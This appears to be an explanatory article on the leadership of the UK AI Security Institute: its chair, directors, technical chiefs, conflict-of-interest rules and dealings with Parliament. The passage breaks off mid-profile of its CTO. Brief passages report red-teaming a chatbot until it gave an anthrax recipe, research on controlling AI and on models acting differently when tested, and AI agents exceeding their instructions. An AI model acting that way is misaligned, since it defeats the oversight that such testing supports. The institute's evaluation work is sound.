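# Who leads the UK AI Security Institute: its chair, directors, technical chiefs and advisory board

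## The institute and its leadership posts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests the most advanced AI models and studies how to make them safer. It began in 2023 as a taskforce chaired by an investor from outside government. Its leadership has always been shared. A chair from business, a director in the civil service, technical chiefs from AI companies and universities, and a board of advisers have all had some part in it.

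Most of the institute's work is evaluating what AI models can do and how easily their safeguards fail. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic let AISI's staff test models, often before public release, and the staff report the weaknesses they find so the company can fix them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. AISI also researches alignment (whether AI systems behave as their makers intend) and control (how to contain systems that do not), gives away its testing software, Inspect, and briefs ministers and allied governments. AISI depends on the companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). It also does not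 decide whether a model goes on sale. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the government would give AISI statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of such powers among the gaps in British AI policy.

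### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the government committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers train on very large datasets. The government announced Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair on 18 June in the press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. In September it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier" is the usual word for the most capable models of the day.

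Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), turned the taskforce into a permanent body and kept its research team, chair and advisory board. The taskforce had also been meant to find new uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities, but those tasks now went to policy teams elsewhere in DSIT. The institute kept the safety work, with three functions: evaluating advanced systems, driving basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers.

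On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, announced the present name, AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications. The initials stayed the same, so "AISI" means the Safety Institute in older documents and the Security Institute in newer ones.

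The institute's funding has been fairly steady for a new government body. In 2023, DSIT promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed that much. In the first half of 2026, the AI Security Institute's About page listed funding of £66 million a financial year, priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing, and the ability to mobilise over £15 million in research grants. The New York Times put total government backing at £360 million without stating a period; at £66 million a year, that would be about five and a half years' funding. The equivalent American body was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

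The newspaper reported roughly 100 AISI employees in May 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a June job advertisement, gave about 200, over 100 of them technical, so the lower figure probably leaves out policy, operations and national security staff. Staff below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000 a year, far less than AI companies offer the same researchers.

### Ministers, officials and advisers

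British government departments have both political and official leaders. The political leaders are ministers, nearly always members of the House of Commons or the House of Lords, whom the prime minister appoints and can dismiss. A secretary of state heads the department, and junior ministers each look after part of its business. While AISI belonged to DSIT, the secretary of state responsible for it was the Technology Secretary. The division of ministerial work can be untidy. For example, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a September 2026 letter from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade in its address.

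Civil servants carry out ministers' policies and normally keep their jobs when the government changes. A department's most senior civil servant is the permanent secretary, who is usually also its accounting officer, personally answerable to Parliament for the proper use of its money. Directors general rank next, and each oversees several areas of work. Below them are directors, who typically run one area with its own staff and budget. AISI was one such area of DSIT.

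AISI's director ranks directly below DSIT's director general for AI. Ollie Ilott, AISI's founding director, took the higher post on an interim basis in August 2025. His official biography, *Ollie Ilott*, listed two responsibilities at that point, AI opportunities and AISI. By June 2026 he was also responsible for policy on online harms, quantum technology, engineering biology and robotics, according to London Tech Week's conference biography, *Ollie Ilot*.

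Advisers are outside this chain of command. A special adviser is a political appointee who works for a particular minister, and the special advisers' code of conduct forbids them to authorise public spending or manage career civil servants. Outside advisers come from business, universities or other fields and are appointed for their expertise, with powers that depend on their terms of appointment. Some advisers are ordinary civil servants, so the job title alone does not reliably show someone's status.

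An adviser can have a lot of influence, especially when advising the prime minister, but has to persuade someone else to hire a researcher, move a team to another problem or approve a contract. A person with authority over staff and money can do these things directly and must account for the result.

Henry de Zoete was a special adviser in the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013. As the prime minister's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024, he led the work of setting up AISI, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*. In March 2026 he took a part-time civil service post as DSIT's adviser on AI and investment, according to Trendall (2026), *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. He first took charge of the institute's staff in August 2026, when he became its director.

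AISI has always been part of central government, first in DSIT and then, under a July 2026 decision, in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC). Parliament has never passed an act to establish it, so no law defines the powers of its chair, director or other leaders. Ministers have renamed the institute, moved it and changed its leadership posts, none of which required legislation.

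### The posts and who has held them

The chair is the institute's outside figurehead and adviser, and does not manage its staff. The director is the senior official who runs the institute and answers for it through the civil service. The chief technology officer (CTO) has been a technical leader who builds the research teams and their programme of work. The chief scientist is the most senior researcher and works with the CTO to shape research strategy across the institute. Research directors each lead one or more teams. Tech Nation's *Research Director*, a 2025 job advertisement, offered a choice of three existing teams (Safeguards, Cyber & Autonomous Systems, or Control) or the chance to propose a new one. The External Advisory Board, which the government announced in September 2023, consists of AI researchers, security officials and other experts who give advice.

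| Post | September 2023 | Late 2024 | Early 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | Ian Hogarth | Ian Hogarth | Ian Hogarth, last confirmed in May 2026; Jade Leung is vice-chair |
| Director | Ollie Ilott | Ollie Ilott | Adam Beaumont (interim) | Henry de Zoete |
| Chief technology officer | No holder on record | Jade Leung | Jade Leung | Vacant on the public record since the end of September |
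| Chief scientist | No holder on record | Geoffrey Irving, though the date he took the title is unclear | Geoffrey Irving | Apparently vacant |
| Research directors | Yarin Gal | Chris Summerfield; Gal's leaving date is unclear | Chris Summerfield; the record may omit others | Record silent |
| External Advisory Board | New; Yoshua Bengio among its members | Continued from the taskforce; membership at this date unclear | In place, with Bengio the only member AISI names | Record silent |

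The directorship is the best documented of these posts. Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, replaced Ilott in autumn 2025, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. He returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) identified de Zoete as his successor and Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer. AISI has since introduced both men as its "Directors" on the page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), although Burnikell's government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, gives his title as chief strategy officer.

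It is harder to tell who holds the scientific posts. Leung's departure as CTO is certain. *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gave the end of September as the date and named no replacement. Irving's departure is less certain. An undated AI Security Institute careers page calls him "Former Chief Scientist" and Gal "Former Research Director", but does not say when either man left or whether anyone replaced him. In October 2026 the institute was inviting expressions of interest from possible research directors, so it still wanted people at that level, but it is unclear how many it already had.

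In June 2026 AISI advertised for a Chief Research Officer to lead on science as the director's equal, but the appointments UKTN reported in August did not include one. According to the public record, in December 2026 AISI had a director and a chief strategy officer but no confirmed holder of any of its most senior scientific posts.

### Two taskforces

On 24 July 2026 Andy Burnham's government announced the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce in *AI to power change at the heart of government*. It is easily confused with the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, the safety research team that became AISI. The new taskforce's job is to direct and carry out the government's whole AI strategy and to spread the use of AI in public services, which is closer to the work that the Frontier AI Taskforce gave up when it became an institute.

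Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister. According to Markson (2026), in *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*, the taskforce unit reports to Narayan and to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, who is the country's most senior civil servant. The unit sits in OPMC, which the same announcement made responsible for AISI, but nothing in the announcement put AISI under the taskforce.

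Some of the confusion comes from the people involved. Ilott, who ran AISI for its first two years, now leads the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce as a director general, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Leung is AISI's vice-chair and also advises the taskforce on security. Both governments also used the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, which Vallance had led, as their model. AISI's website has added to the confusion. At the end of November 2026, it still described the institute as part of DSIT, which the government had already abolished.

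## The outside chair

Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, came to government from the technology business. He had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had invested in AI companies. Since 2018 he had co-written the annual *State of AI* report, and he was also a visiting professor at University College London. According to his Wikipedia biography, he wrote in the Financial Times that a "race to God-like AI" might lead to human extinction.

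### Appointment and terms

Hogarth was a direct ministerial appointee of the Technology Secretary, according to *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (DSIT, 2024). Ministers can make such appointments without the open competition that public appointments normally involve. Chloe Smith was Technology Secretary in June 2023, and Michelle Donelan held the post by September. Hogarth reported jointly to the Technology Secretary and the prime minister.

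The government's June announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, gave no term of office, hours or pay. DSIT later listed three consecutive terms in the register. The first ran for 18 months from 12 June 2023, the second for two months from 12 December 2024, and the third from 10 February to 9 December 2025. Elsewhere in the register, DSIT gives his appointment date as 14 June 2023.

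Hogarth's time commitment is on record only for his third term. Ian Murray (2025), a DSIT minister, told Parliament in the written answer *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* that it was ten days a year, or about eight days over the ten-month term. By comparison, Yoshua Bengio had 26 days a year to chair the International AI Safety Report, and Lord Willetts had 36 to chair the Regulatory Innovation Office. Ten days is enough for regular advice and some public appearances, but not for running an organisation. Hogarth probably spent far more time on the job in 2023, when the taskforce was hiring its first team and preparing for an international summit.

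Hogarth's pay is unclear. Murray was asked for each appointee's annual remuneration and introduced the list as including it, but gave no figures.

### Researchers, models and Downing Street

Hogarth began by recruiting. When he arrived, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused a PhD to join in April. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report on 7 September, 11 weeks into the work, and in it Hogarth put the new team's combined experience at over 50 years. The total had reached 150 years by 30 October, the date of Hogarth's second report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023).

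Counting years of experience flatters a team, since one senior academic can add a decade or more, and it does not show how many people had joined. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published in May, put the team at over 30 technical researchers.

Some of the early experts kept other jobs or came on loan. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, helped plan the research programme before the summit. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment to develop tests of AI's effects on society. The taskforce also had 11 partner organisations by the end of October, so it could begin research before it had a full staff. ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves and adapt, worked on risks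 just beyond the current frontier. Trail of Bits, a security company, studied how AI might affect cyberattacks.

Hogarth's part in securing access to companies' models is harder to establish. AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access before the government announced his appointment, but the promise still had to be turned into tests. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, companies including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to collaborate with governments on safety evaluations. In the 2024 Budget, the Chancellor announced that the institute had tested a frontier model before its release. Hogarth had invested in AI companies, which presumably helped in dealing with them, but he did not describe negotiating with them himself in the first or fourth report.

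There is better evidence of help from Downing Street. Ollie Ilott left his job running the prime minister's domestic private office to become the taskforce's director, and Hogarth thanked Rishi Sunak for releasing him. Downing Street's data science team, 10DS, also worked with the taskforce on computing for its researchers. Hogarth's direct line to Sunak may have made both easier to arrange, but Sunak had made AI safety a personal priority and might have agreed to them whoever was chair.

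### The progress reports

Four progress reports came out in Hogarth's first year. They were unusually personal for government documents and included jokes about civil service jargon. In the first, Hogarth invited researchers to apply and outside organisations to offer help, and announced a plan to make the team ten times larger. In the fourth, he advertised a new office in San Francisco and asked readers to try Inspect, the institute's testing software. Hogarth could not hire anyone himself, but the reports let him find candidates and partners and set public expectations for the institute.

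The first and fourth reports are personal in tone, but in them Hogarth credited decisions and results to "we", the team or ministers, and presented no decision as his alone. In the first, he used "I" four times: once to describe the department as he found it, once in a joke about learning to "speak 'civil service'", and twice to thank people. He used it more often in the fourth, but only to thank people, express pride in the team and give general opinions.

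| Work | Progress report | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting Rajkumar | First | Michelle Donelan |
| Building the first research team | First | The taskforce team, with Donelan's support |
| Bringing in Ilott as director | First | "We", with thanks to the prime minister |
| Creating the advisory board | First and fourth | "We" |
| Tripling research capacity and reaching 11 partners | Second | No individual in the government's summary |
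| Making Jade Leung chief technology officer | Fourth | "We" |
| Releasing Inspect and opening the San Francisco office | Fourth | "We" |
| Agreements with the American and Canadian institutes | Fourth | Donelan |
| Organising the Bletchley summit | Fourth | The prime minister |

This is weak evidence about who made each decision. Company founders tend to write "we" whoever decided, and a chair would have been unwise to claim choices that formally belonged to ministers or officials. The "we" in Hogarth's account of opening a San Francisco office could mean Hogarth, Ilott, Donelan or all of them. He credited ministers more specifically, describing the institute as part of an AI strategy "driven by the Prime Minister and Secretary of State Michelle Donelan" and leaving it to Donelan to announce a new programme on making society more resilient to AI risks.

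Hogarth also used the fourth report to explain where research was going. Its main subject was agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. He wrote that agents were a big topic inside the institute, whose teams were building tests of whether they could commit crimes such as cyberattacks from start to finish. Again, he wrote as a spokesman for the institute and did not say who had chosen the subject.

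### What the chair could not do

The June announcement promised the taskforce the same "delegated authority" as the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, so that the chair and the team could make decisions quickly. The trade publication Tech Monitor took this authority to cover investments as well as policy suggestions.

The first progress report ended by describing more ordinary arrangements. The taskforce was part of DSIT, and the Treasury controlled its spending as it did the rest of the department's. DSIT's ministers and its permanent secretary, as accounting officer, answered to Parliament for the taskforce, and Hogarth did not.

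Hogarth also did not manage civil servants. In September 2023 he wrote that Ilott would lead the civil service team, and compared Ilott's energy to that of General Groves, the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project. Like other outside advisers, Hogarth could recommend a researcher or a contract but could not approve either.

He probably still helped to choose suppliers and partners, at least in the early months, with officials responsible for the final approval. One of his conflict-of-interest rules required him to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. DSIT would hardly have needed that rule if he took no part in procurement.

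### An AI investor in charge of testing AI

When Hogarth became chair he held investments in Anthropic, whose models the taskforce was going to test. He also had investments in Stability AI, known for its image generator; Conjecture, an AI safety start-up; and Lakera, which sells protection against attacks on AI systems. DSIT judged all four to be directly within the taskforce's scope.

These holdings could have caused trouble in several ways. A chair might favour one of the companies when the taskforce awarded a contract, or use what he learned about an unreleased model as an investor. He might press for tests that were easier on a company he partly owned, or harder on its rivals. There is no sign that Hogarth did any of this, but the public could not have been confident in the test results if he had kept the shares.

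Hogarth agreed to sell, and by February 2025 he had disposed of his holdings in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, along with an investment in the AI company Faculty that DSIT had considered out of scope. The shares were sold at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he did not benefit from any later rise in their value. He apparently kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged not to profit personally from them.

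DSIT's agreement with Hogarth also required him to withdraw from procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and barred him from sharing non-public information from the job with his outside interests. The duty to withdraw did not cover decisions about which models to test or what to publish. The main protection against conflicts of interest in those decisions was that he had given up the relevant investments.

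The agreement allowed him to stay at Plural, where he continued to invest in technology companies as a general partner. He agreed to take no part in Plural's decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope, and to have no direct economic interest in such companies except for small passive stakes held through a fund. He also remained a director of several other companies, including Proxima Fusion, Unitary and Phasecraft, which he chaired.

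On 22 September 2023 Baroness Stowell, chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, wrote to DSIT asking for more information about how it was handling Hogarth's possible conflicts of interest. The permanent secretary, Sarah Munby (2023), replied four weeks later that she had gone through his direct and indirect holdings in detail, and that she and Hogarth had signed a statement setting out what he would do about them. She refused to publish the statement because it was commercially sensitive, but offered to meet the committee.

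Four months after Hogarth started, Munby also wrote that they "are putting in place" measures for each holding. According to the June announcement, the measures would apply from the start of his role, and DSIT later said the agreement had been in force since 14 June. These statements are compatible if Hogarth accepted the rules at once and the sales took longer. In that case, he may still have owned some of the shares while the taskforce was choosing its first partners and preparing its first tests. DSIT has given no dates for the sales.

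DSIT first published its register of the chair's interests on 18 October 2024, a year after Munby had declined to release the signed statement. By then the institute had been testing unreleased models for months. The register contains most of what the committee could have wanted to know, including the names of the companies and the basis for the sale price. DSIT did not explain how it decided which companies were in scope, so outsiders have to rely on its judgement. The safeguards look fairly strong, especially the fixed price, but the public had to take them on trust for 16 months.

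### The chair since 2024

Hogarth was most visible between his appointment and the fourth progress report in May 2024. He spoke for the institute again in February 2025, when Fortune (2025) quoted him defending its name change. By then he was committed to working ten days a year.

The institute's directors have since taken over much of the public role. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, wrote *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). AISI's June 2026 advertisement for a permanent director listed duties that included advising ministers, representing Britain abroad and dealing with AI developers, and did not mention a chair. In 2023 the chair reported to the prime minister, but the institute's November 2026 letter to Andy Burnham came from its director, de Zoete, and its chief strategy officer, Burnikell.

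It is unclear whether Hogarth is still chair. His last recorded term ended on 9 December 2025, and nine days later Murray included the post in a list of appointments "that have now ended". But the AI Security Institute's About page still listed him as chair in the first half of 2026. Ministers may have reappointed him, or the page may have been out of date. It lists Beaumont as interim director, a post he had held since autumn 2025, so the institute could have written the list before Hogarth's term ended.

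A year has now passed since Hogarth's third term ended, with no public notice of a reappointment or a departure. Some delay in announcing a new term would not be unusual, but DSIT added his second term, which began in December 2024, to the register the following February. Murray's answer, the firmest evidence available, suggests that Hogarth's formal appointment lapsed in December 2025, at least for a time. The post of chair still seems to exist, since the Cabinet Office made Leung vice-chair in September 2026, but the announcement did not name a chair.

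## The civil-service director

AISI's director has authority over its staff and money, which the chair lacks. By June 2026 AISI had about 200 staff and £66 million a year. The director also has to keep companies' unreleased models secure, advise ministers and work with other parts of government, including the intelligence agencies. Ollie Ilott, who came from Downing Street, and Adam Beaumont, who came from GCHQ, were the two directors while AISI belonged to DSIT. Henry de Zoete took over in August 2026.

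### Running the institute

A director's power to spend comes from more senior officials, as DSIT (2026) explained in its accounting officer system statement, published shortly before the government abolished the department. The Treasury sets limits within which a department can spend without asking for approval. DSIT's permanent secretary delegated spending authority within those limits to the directors general, and it then passed down to directors and deputy directors. A director could take charge of projects too small for the department's investment committee. Bigger projects went to the committee, and a director general had to oversee any that were especially risky or that ministers had publicly promised.

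AISI was part of DSIT itself, so it does not appear in the department's list of separate public bodies. That list includes the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research. Bodies of its kind have an independent board, and usually their own chief executive answers to Parliament for their money. AISI had no such board, and the department's permanent secretary was personally answerable for what it spent.

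Security has been part of the job from the start, because the institute handles other organisations' secrets. Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the Bletchley summit, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November that the early access agreements with AI companies were "hugely complex" because of the commercial secrets, intellectual property and security involved (*Oral evidence*, 2023). The companies agreed not to use the institute's test questions to train future models. The institute did not ask for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because its testers only needed the kind of access the public would have.

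The director advises on policy but does not make it, and cannot stop a company from releasing a model. DSIT wrote in the institute's founding document that it expected the institute to give technical support to the rest of government, including a DSIT unit that tracked AI risks across departments.

Staff one level below the director do much of the management. Before becoming chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell was deputy director of AISI's Research Unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical research and evaluation teams, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. The director was responsible for this work but did not necessarily run it day to day.

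### From director to minister

DSIT had what its permanent secretary called "a traditional management cascade of authority". AISI's director reported to a director general, who reported to the permanent secretary, who served the secretary of state. A junior minister usually looked after AISI on the secretary of state's behalf. From September 2025 that minister was Kanishka Narayan.

| Level | November 2023 | November 2024 | Early 2026 |
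|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of state | Michelle Donelan | Peter Kyle | Liz Kendall |
| Permanent secretary | Sarah Munby | Sarah Munby | Emran Mian |
| Director general | Emran Mian | Emran Mian | Ollie Ilott (interim) |
| Director of AISI | Ollie Ilott | Ollie Ilott | Adam Beaumont (interim) |

Mian was director general for digital technologies and telecoms in the first two of these periods. He was almost certainly Ilott's manager, since he answered for the institute in front of MPs, though no published chart shows this. In November 2023 MPs asked him why the government needed the institute, how much money it had and where it would find experts. Mian replied that companies should not be left to check their own work, and that the science of testing was new enough to need public money. He said officials had "worried at times" about recruitment but had been pleasantly surprised by the people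 they attracted. When asked whether the institute was fully operational, he first said that it was in many ways, but then said that it was not.

Mian became permanent secretary in July 2025, and Ilott became interim director general for AI a month later. Each moved up one level, so for the following year the two officials directly above AISI's director were people who had been involved with the institute since its first months.

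### Ollie Ilott, 2023–2025

Ilott had experience organising new government teams but no recorded background in AI research. He worked at the Institute for Government, a think tank, before joining the civil service in 2017 to work on Brexit. Another biography, also titled *Ollie Ilott*, describes him as a Brexit negotiator. During the pandemic he led the strategy team of the Cabinet Office's COVID-19 Taskforce, which he had helped set up. He then became deputy principal private secretary to the prime minister, running the domestic affairs team.

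The prime minister's private office controls what reaches him and passes his decisions to departments. Ilott would have known which officials could get something approved quickly. That was probably more useful to the taskforce in 2023 than technical knowledge, since it could hire experts. During the pandemic, he had also worked in a team that the government set up in a hurry to work on a subject few officials understood.

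The institute changed quickly under Ilott. The AI Security Institute's *Third progress report*, published between October 2023 and May 2024, announced 23 new researchers, senior recruits from Google DeepMind and Oxford, and the start of tests on models before their release. It is hard to say how much of this was his doing. The chair found candidates, ministers negotiated with companies and foreign governments, and the researchers designed the tests. But hiring staff and paying for their work had to go through the civil service team that Ilott led.

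### Promoted above his own institute

Ilott was promoted to interim director general in August 2025, which put him in charge of the institute he had run for two years and the official who would replace him there. According to his official biography, *Ollie Ilott*, his only other responsibility at first was AI opportunities, the government's programme to build up the AI industry and spread the use of AI.

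This gave AISI a boss who knew its staff and understood why a government department was paying people to test whether chatbots would explain how to make anthrax. He also had a seat among the department's senior leaders, who managed its main risks. But his successor had less freedom than an ordinary new director, since any change of direction would need the agreement of Ilott, who had set the existing one. Ilott was also responsible for both the growth of AI and the study of its dangers, which could compete for money and ministers' attention. There is no public record of Ilott overruling Beaumont, or of a dispute between them.

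AISI soon became a smaller part of his job. DSIT reorganised its groups on 1 April 2026, and the Artificial Intelligence group became Emerging Technology and AI, according to its annual report (DSIT, 2026). This is probably why he had taken on other technologies by June.

### Adam Beaumont, 2025–2026

The government did not announce Beaumont's appointment. AISI confirmed that he was interim director about a month after he started, when Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, asked about it. Departments often fill interim posts without publicity, but AISI was the best-known body of its kind in the world, and the government had issued a press release about its chair in 2023, even though the chair did not manage anyone.

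Beaumont had worked in government since 2007 and, as with many people from intelligence agencies, there was little about him online. As GCHQ's chief AI officer, he had overseen efforts to understand AI threats and to get the intelligence community to adopt AI. According to his official AI Security Institute biography, *Adam Beaumont*, he also led an AI research laboratory, helped to manage the response to major terrorist incidents, and advised on security and defence policy in London and Washington. He therefore had more technical experience than Ilott, but most of it was secret, so outsiders could not judge it.

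In a statement to Transformer, Beaumont said he wanted to help AISI become "a lasting authority on AI security". He said it would help Britain and its partners deal with AI's challenges for decades, although nobody yet knew exactly what AI would look like in 10, 20 or 30 years. He said officials should admit this uncertainty and build up evidence so that government could act "with proportion and confidence". Beaumont served as interim director for just under a year before returning to GCHQ.

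When Beaumont left, AISI thanked him for guiding it "through rapid growth", UKTN reported. The technical team had roughly tripled between May 2024 and March 2026, but Ilott was director for most of that time, so Beaumont's part in the growth is unclear.

### Did AISI turn towards national security?

Transformer wrote that Beaumont's appointment "appears to cement" AISI's focus on national security and would probably bring the institute closer to the intelligence agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, described the appointment as a step away from safety and towards security and defence, and noted that similar institutes around the world were changing in the same way.

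National security had been part of the institute's work since 2023. The founding document covered both safety and security, and argued that some tests required such sensitive knowledge that only governments could run them. It listed four early priorities: misuse by criminals and other attackers, effects on society, the strength of models' safeguards, and loss of human control. The head of GCHQ was already on the advisory board.

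The links with defence also came before Beaumont. In February 2025, Ilott was still director and Beaumont was at GCHQ. Kyle wrote that month, in his letter about the new name, that AISI worked closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess what AI could do in sensitive areas of science. It also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. At the time, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interpreted the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to using frontier AI in defence and national security.

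Cybersecurity became more prominent during Beaumont's year. In April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety tests, according to The New York Times. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It also found that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI were much faster at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. In May it reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, as Narayan (2026) later told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update*. AISI would have paid more attention to hacking in 2026 under any director, because it tests the most dangerous abilities of new models and they had become much better at hacking.

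In May 2026 AISI was still studying other subjects, including how AI could manipulate people and whether models behaved differently when they recognised a test. Beaumont told the newspaper that one of his major fears was AI's ability to mimic human behaviour. In June AISI published RealityTest, which tests in five languages whether AI systems admit to being AI when people ask. This work has some relevance to fraud but little to defence.

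There is a better case that AISI had narrowed its work on social harms. At the Bletchley summit, its researchers showed that a chatbot gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class. AISI's founding document listed biased answers and discrimination among its priorities, but The New York Times did not mention them in its account of the institute's main research in 2026. The newspaper may have left this work out, and any narrowing may well have begun when the institute was renamed, before Beaumont arrived.

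Secrecy is harder to judge. AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, but Mian had already told MPs in 2023 that it could not be open about its most sensitive tests. Under Beaumont it also released some of its evaluation software and published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Transformer's interpretation fits the evidence better than Hersey's. AISI had moved towards security before Beaumont arrived, and choosing him made a return to its broader 2023 programme less likely. The published work does not show that he moved AISI away from safety. He may have brought it closer to GCHQ in ways that are not public. Spending by team would be the best test of whether AISI's priorities changed, but AISI does not publish it.

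### Answering to Parliament

Ministers answer to Parliament for AISI's policies, and the permanent secretary answers for its money. Civil servants who give evidence to a parliamentary committee speak on their ministers' behalf, and the committees often heard from people more senior than the director. After Mian's appearance in November 2023, Donelan and Munby answered the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's questions on AI governance on 13 December (*Oral evidence*, 2023). A year later, Kyle brought Mian and another director general to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). Ilott was not a witness at any of these sessions.

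In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, which was finishing an inquiry into AI and the future of work, asked to meet AISI. On 8 July it questioned Narayan and two other ministers in what its chair, Liam Byrne, called the final panel, according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

Nearly two months later, on 7 September, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that AISI had confirmed the request only that week and had then offered a date in the conference recess, when MPs are away at their parties' annual conferences. He wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" and that the committee needed the institute's evidence to complete its inquiry. He asked for an answer by 15 September and sent a copy to Narayan.

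De Zoete had been director for only a few weeks, and Beaumont was still in charge when the request arrived. The country had since changed prime minister, and the government had abolished AISI's department. These changes probably explain much of the delay, although an institute with about 200 staff should still have been able to reply.

On the same day as Byrne's complaint, Narayan gave the House of Commons a written statement about AI agents that had gone beyond their instructions over the summer, including one incident that AISI had reported itself. The minister informed Parliament, as the normal rules of accountability require, but the committee took its complaint about the meeting straight to the director.

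No reply from AISI is on the public record. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September and welcomed Byrne's plan for a hearing on AI security, but Narayan was answering a later letter about regulation. The committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had already invited AISI to that hearing, as it announced in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026).

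The hearing took place on 13 October, about three months after the original request. The programme for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) listed de Zoete on the last panel with Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, and Alexandra Jones, a director general in the business department. The next day, the committee confirmed in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that AISI had appeared. The hearing opened a new inquiry, so it is unclear whether AISI ever gave the evidence Byrne had wanted for the old one.

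Byrne said after the hearing that senior officials, whom he did not name, had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act" on AI safety. De Zoete could not have made that decision, because proposing new laws is up to ministers.

The quarrel over the meeting does not seem to have lasted. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work "invaluable" and asked the government to protect its access to talent. On 30 November Byrne questioned Andy Burnham about AI systems that improve themselves, and the prime minister replied by reading from a letter that de Zoete and Burnikell had just sent him. The two officials had warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Burnham released the letter that day. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with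 Andy Burnham*.

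## The chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser

Jade Leung was AISI's chief technology officer (CTO) until the end of September 2026. During her last 13 months as CTO, a role in which she worked under the institute's director, she was also the prime minister's AI adviser and reported directly to him.

### From OpenAI to the taskforce

Leung's field was AI governance, the study of how companies and governments should make decisions about AI. She wrote her doctorate on it at Oxford and helped found the research centre GovAI, where she was head of research and partnerships, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. She worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to National Technology News' *UK government appoints former OpenAI executive as new AI adviser*. There she led work on regulation, international governance and safety protocols, which are the rules a company sets itself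 for developing more powerful models.

The Frontier AI Taskforce announced in a report on 30 October 2023, the week of the Bletchley summit, that it had recruited Leung. Hogarth wrote in the report that persuading leading researchers to join the government had been the hardest part of building the taskforce, because it could not match what AI companies paid. Leung took a large pay cut, according to TIME's September 2024 profile *Jade Leung*. She told the magazine that a body that represents the public, not the companies that develop AI, should make decisions about governing it.

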